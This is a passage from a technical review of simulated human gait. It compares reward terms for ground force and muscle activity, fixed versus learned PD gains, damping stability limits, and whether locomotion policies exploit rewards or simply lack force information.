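The joint angles were nearly the same in all three groups, so an observer could not tell from the motion and ground forces alone which muscle pattern had produced them.

The 0.973 agreement shows that the model can walk this way with human-like activity in the measured muscles. Because training rewarded this agreement, it doesn't show that the model can predict human muscle activity. The EMG reward also made tracking less accurate at some joints, such as the ankle, and most of the model's muscles haven't been checked.

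The effort penalty brought muscle activity somewhat closer to the man's without using his EMG. But the average correlation only rose from 0.479 to 0.566, so saving effort can't fully explain how people use their muscles. *Optimizing Human Gait by Reducing Metabolic Cost with Imitation Learning* also reports better muscle patterns and ground forces after adding a penalty on metabolic cost.

Wei and colleagues also counted how many basic patterns they needed to describe the variation in joint angles and in muscle activity. A single pattern accounted for about half of the variation in joint angles, while the variation in muscle activity was spread over many patterns. This fits the idea that muscles have much more freedom than joints, but a model with 700 muscle signals and only 85 joint coordinates would probably show some difference like this anyway.

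### Walking with and without a reward for ground force

Ground forces hardly varied between those 50 policies, but another study of a single walker found that they could be badly wrong. In *Beyond Motion Imitation* (also cited as *Imitation learning from human motion alone does not guarantee biomechanically plausible gait kinetics*), Liu, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a motor-driven model to copy one person's walk. One version of the reward compared only motion, while others added the measured ground force and the centre of pressure under each foot.

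The joint angles matched the recording with or without the extra terms. With the terms, the ground forces and the torques at the hip, knee and ankle came significantly closer to the measured ones in both size and timing.

The centre of pressure sets the leverage of the ground force. If a foot carries 700 newtons and the centre of pressure is 1 centimetre too far forward, the ankle torque is wrong by 7 newton-metres, which is 14% of a 50 newton-metre torque. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of about the same size.

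The torques were still jerkier than a person's, probably because the motors lacked the smoothing effect of muscle. The knee torques matched less well than the others. The study covered only one walking condition.

One likely reason the two studies disagree is that Liu and colleagues applied an outside force to the pelvis. Jammot and Özdil point out that with this force, Yuan and Kitani's residual force, the contact forces did not have to account for the whole acceleration of the body. If the outside force lifts the pelvis with 100 newtons, the feet can push with 100 newtons less and the motion stays the same. The motion therefore no longer determines even the total ground force, which leaves much more for a separate force reward to correct.

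*KinTwin* (2025), which copies both healthy and impaired movement from video without markers on the body, also uses outside forces. Li and colleagues note that these forces make it easier to follow a recording closely, which *KinTwin* does slightly better than their own model. But they also make the model less useful for inferring muscle and ground forces.

### Why fixed PD gains trade motion against force

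Jammot and Özdil investigated whether the PD controllers were causing the wrong forces. In nearly all the motor-driven characters described so far, these controllers have fixed stiffness and damping (together called gains), and the policy chooses only the target angle. In their study, the policy could move the target up to 0.5 radians away from the recorded angle.

This limits the torque the controller can deliver. Suppose an ankle needs 120 newton-metres to push off. When the ankle is at its recorded angle, the controller can deliver at most stiffness × 0.5, so the stiffness must be at least 240 newton-metres per radian. With a stiffness of 150, the limit is 75 newton-metres, so the policy can't match both the recorded pose and the force. To reach 120, the ankle has to lag behind the recording by another 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees.

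The obvious answer is a stiffer joint, but a stiff joint also needs more damping to stop it from oscillating, and the simulator's time step limits the damping. Consider a free joint with inertia I that turns at some speed, and ignore its stiffness for the moment. Over a step of length h, damping changes the speed to

new speed = speed × (1 − h × damping ÷ I)

The speed dies away only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires

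damping < 2I ÷ h

For a light foot with an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² and a time step of 2 milliseconds, the limit is 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.002 = 10 newton-metre-seconds per radian. The table shows what happens to a foot that starts at 1 radian per second.

| Damping | Factor per step | Size of the speed after 10 steps (20 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.006 rad/s |
| 8 | −0.6 | 0.006 rad/s |
| 10 | −1 | 1 rad/s |
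| 12 | −1.4 | 29 rad/s |

With a damping of 12, each step overcorrects. The foot reverses direction every 2 milliseconds and moves faster each time, until the torque reaches the motor's limit and flips between its two extremes. Damping can't add energy in continuous time, but the engine holds the torque constant for a whole step, which lets the simulated joint gain energy. A related error propelled Sims's twitching swimmers. Shortening the step to 1 millisecond would double the largest stable damping.

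Damping also lowers the limit on stiffness that semi-implicit steps impose:

stiffness < 4I ÷ h² − 2 × damping ÷ h

For the same foot with a damping of 5, this allows a stiffness of 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 newton-metres per radian. An ankle needs far less, so the damping limit matters first.

The inertia in these formulas changes during a stride, so a fixed setting that suits one phase is wrong for the other. High damping is safe when the foot is on the ground, because the ankle has to move the whole body above it, but when the foot is in the air, the ankle moves only the foot.

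Jammot and Özdil tested both limits on a 20-centimetre rod that swings on a hinge and presses its tip against the floor. By their formulas, the rod needed a stiffness of at least 32 and a damping below 20. With a fixed stiffness of 8, the force error was 37 newtons, compared with a peak force of about 88 newtons. At a stiffness of 48 or more, the error was only about 1 newton. The angle error stayed between 9 and 13 degrees throughout, so it gave little sign of the missing force. When they raised the damping from 15 to 25, the torque became more than ten times as jerky.

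### Letting the policy change the gains

The remedy is to let the policy set every joint's stiffness and damping, as well as its target, 100 times a second. The policy can raise or lower a joint's normal stiffness by a factor of about 3.5 and its normal damping by a factor of about 4.5. A short delay smooths the changes.

The policy was trained on 20 hours of recordings from 129 people who walked, ran, stood, moved sideways, bent and jumped on force plates. Each person had their own simulated body, which had no arms. The reward combined tracking with terms for the ground force and centre of pressure. The policy's input included an estimate of the ground forces that another program had calculated from the motion, but never the measured forces.

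The policy learned to stiffen the ankle as the load on it grew. During a walking step, stiffness rose from 0.6 times its normal value at heel strike to 1.5 times at push-off. Damping peaked earlier and fell to about a third of normal by the time the foot left the ground. While the foot was in the air, damping stayed below the stability limit 99.99% of the time.

The table compares four ways of driving the same bodies, all trained with the force reward and tested on new clips of the same people. The first column is the average share of a clip that the model completed before falling, and the last four columns are correlations with measured forces.

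| Control | Clip completed | Joint-angle error | Vertical force, walking | Vertical force, standing | Vertical force, all activities | Sideways force, all activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains | 93.0% | 2.9° | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Direct torques | 95.4% | 4.5° | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 80 leg muscles | 84.8% | 7.2° | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Learned gains | 96.9% | 2.3° | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

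Every method came close to the measured vertical force in walking, where one foot carries the whole load for most of the stride. Matching the force was much harder in standing, even though fixed gains copied the joint angles to within 1.3 degrees. Both feet stay on the ground, so the motion gives little information about how they share the load. The correlation with measured force was low in standing, but this exaggerates the error somewhat, because the force barely changes when a person stands still. With fixed gains, the typical error under a foot was about 10% of body weight.

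The muscle-driven models produced the smoothest torques and did well in walking and running, but they often fell when bending or jumping. Like Li and colleagues' model, they had tendons that don't stretch. A more biologically realistic body was not enough to produce humanlike forces in all six activities.

Jammot and Özdil then retrained all four versions without the ground-force reward. All four matched the joint angles more accurately and the vertical force less accurately. Direct torques had matched the vertical force slightly better than learned gains with the force reward, but matched it worse without it. So the choice of controller affects which forces appear when the reward doesn't include them, but tracking the motion more closely doesn't reproduce human forces.

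Much of the advantage over fixed gains also depends on the numerical method. Stable PD calculates the torque from the state at the end of the time step instead of the beginning, which removes the damping limit.

| Method and gains | Joint-angle error | Vertical force | Sideways force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PD, fixed | 2.91° | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary PD, learned | 2.28° | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Stable PD, fixed | 2.44° | 0.75 | 0.65 |
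| Stable PD, learned | 2.22° | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Stable PD with doubled gains, fixed | 2.10° | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Stable PD with doubled gains, learned | 2.07° | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Learned gains improved the correlation for sideways force by 0.17 with ordinary PD. With stable PD the improvement was 0.05, and with doubled gains only 0.01. The simulator's time step therefore caused most of the original gap. The advantage in vertical force also shrank but did not disappear, which fits the explanation that adjustable stiffness helps divide the load between the feet.

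The accuracy of the policy's forces also depended partly on the activities it had trained on. When the team left walking out of training and then tested the policy on walking, the joint-angle error rose from 1.7 to 3.4 degrees, and the correlation for vertical force fell from 0.98 to 0.66. The timing of the ankle's damping was almost unchanged, but the ankle stiffened less than half as much at push-off.

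A high force correlation doesn't rule out physically impossible predictions. GaitDynamics, a program that predicts ground forces from motion without simulating a body, had a correlation of 0.91 for vertical force, higher than any of the controllers. But in jumps it predicted a force under the feet in 39% of the frames when the person was airborne, compared with 17% for learned gains. It also placed the centre of pressure outside the foot in 17% of the frames with a load. The simulated bodies almost never did this, because the engine allows force only where the foot touches the floor.

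### Exploitation or missing information

Wrong forces are exploitation only if they help the policy earn more reward. Someone who stands with 60% of their weight on the left foot can hold exactly the same pose with 50%. A reward for motion gives both the same score, so it can't steer training toward the human solution, and the result depends on the starting network, the random exploration and the controller.

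The 50 walking policies mostly seem to fit this description. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the model for human-like muscle activity, it could produce that activity and still walk in nearly the same way, so the unusual muscle patterns had done little to help it track the recorded motion. The ankle may be an exception, since its tracking became less accurate.

It is harder to tell whether the results from the 129 participants show exploitation. Joint angles matched the recordings more closely without the force reward, which suggests that the policies could track better by using forces less like a human's. That would be a mild form of exploitation. But any added goal can make tracking worse, and a simplified body may be unable to match both the motion and the forces of a real one.

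Outside forces are a clearer case. Jammot and Özdil rebuilt SimPoE, an earlier controller that can push on the model's pelvis from outside, and trained it with their own reward. This push supplied more than half of the sideways force, and without it the model completed 85% of each clip on average instead of 96%. The designers had allowed this force, which no human body has, and the policy used it because it helped the model stay up.

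The unstable damping, by contrast, is a simulator error that mostly harms the policy, like the false contacts that threw cans out of baskets. If the damping is so high that the character shakes, both its motion and its forces become less accurate.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could first train a policy with rewards for matching measured forces or EMG, then remove those rewards and continue training on motion alone. If the forces drifted away from the human ones while the tracking score stayed the same, the motion reward would only be missing information about forces. If the tracking score rose as the forces drifted, the policy would be improving its score by using forces that people don't use.
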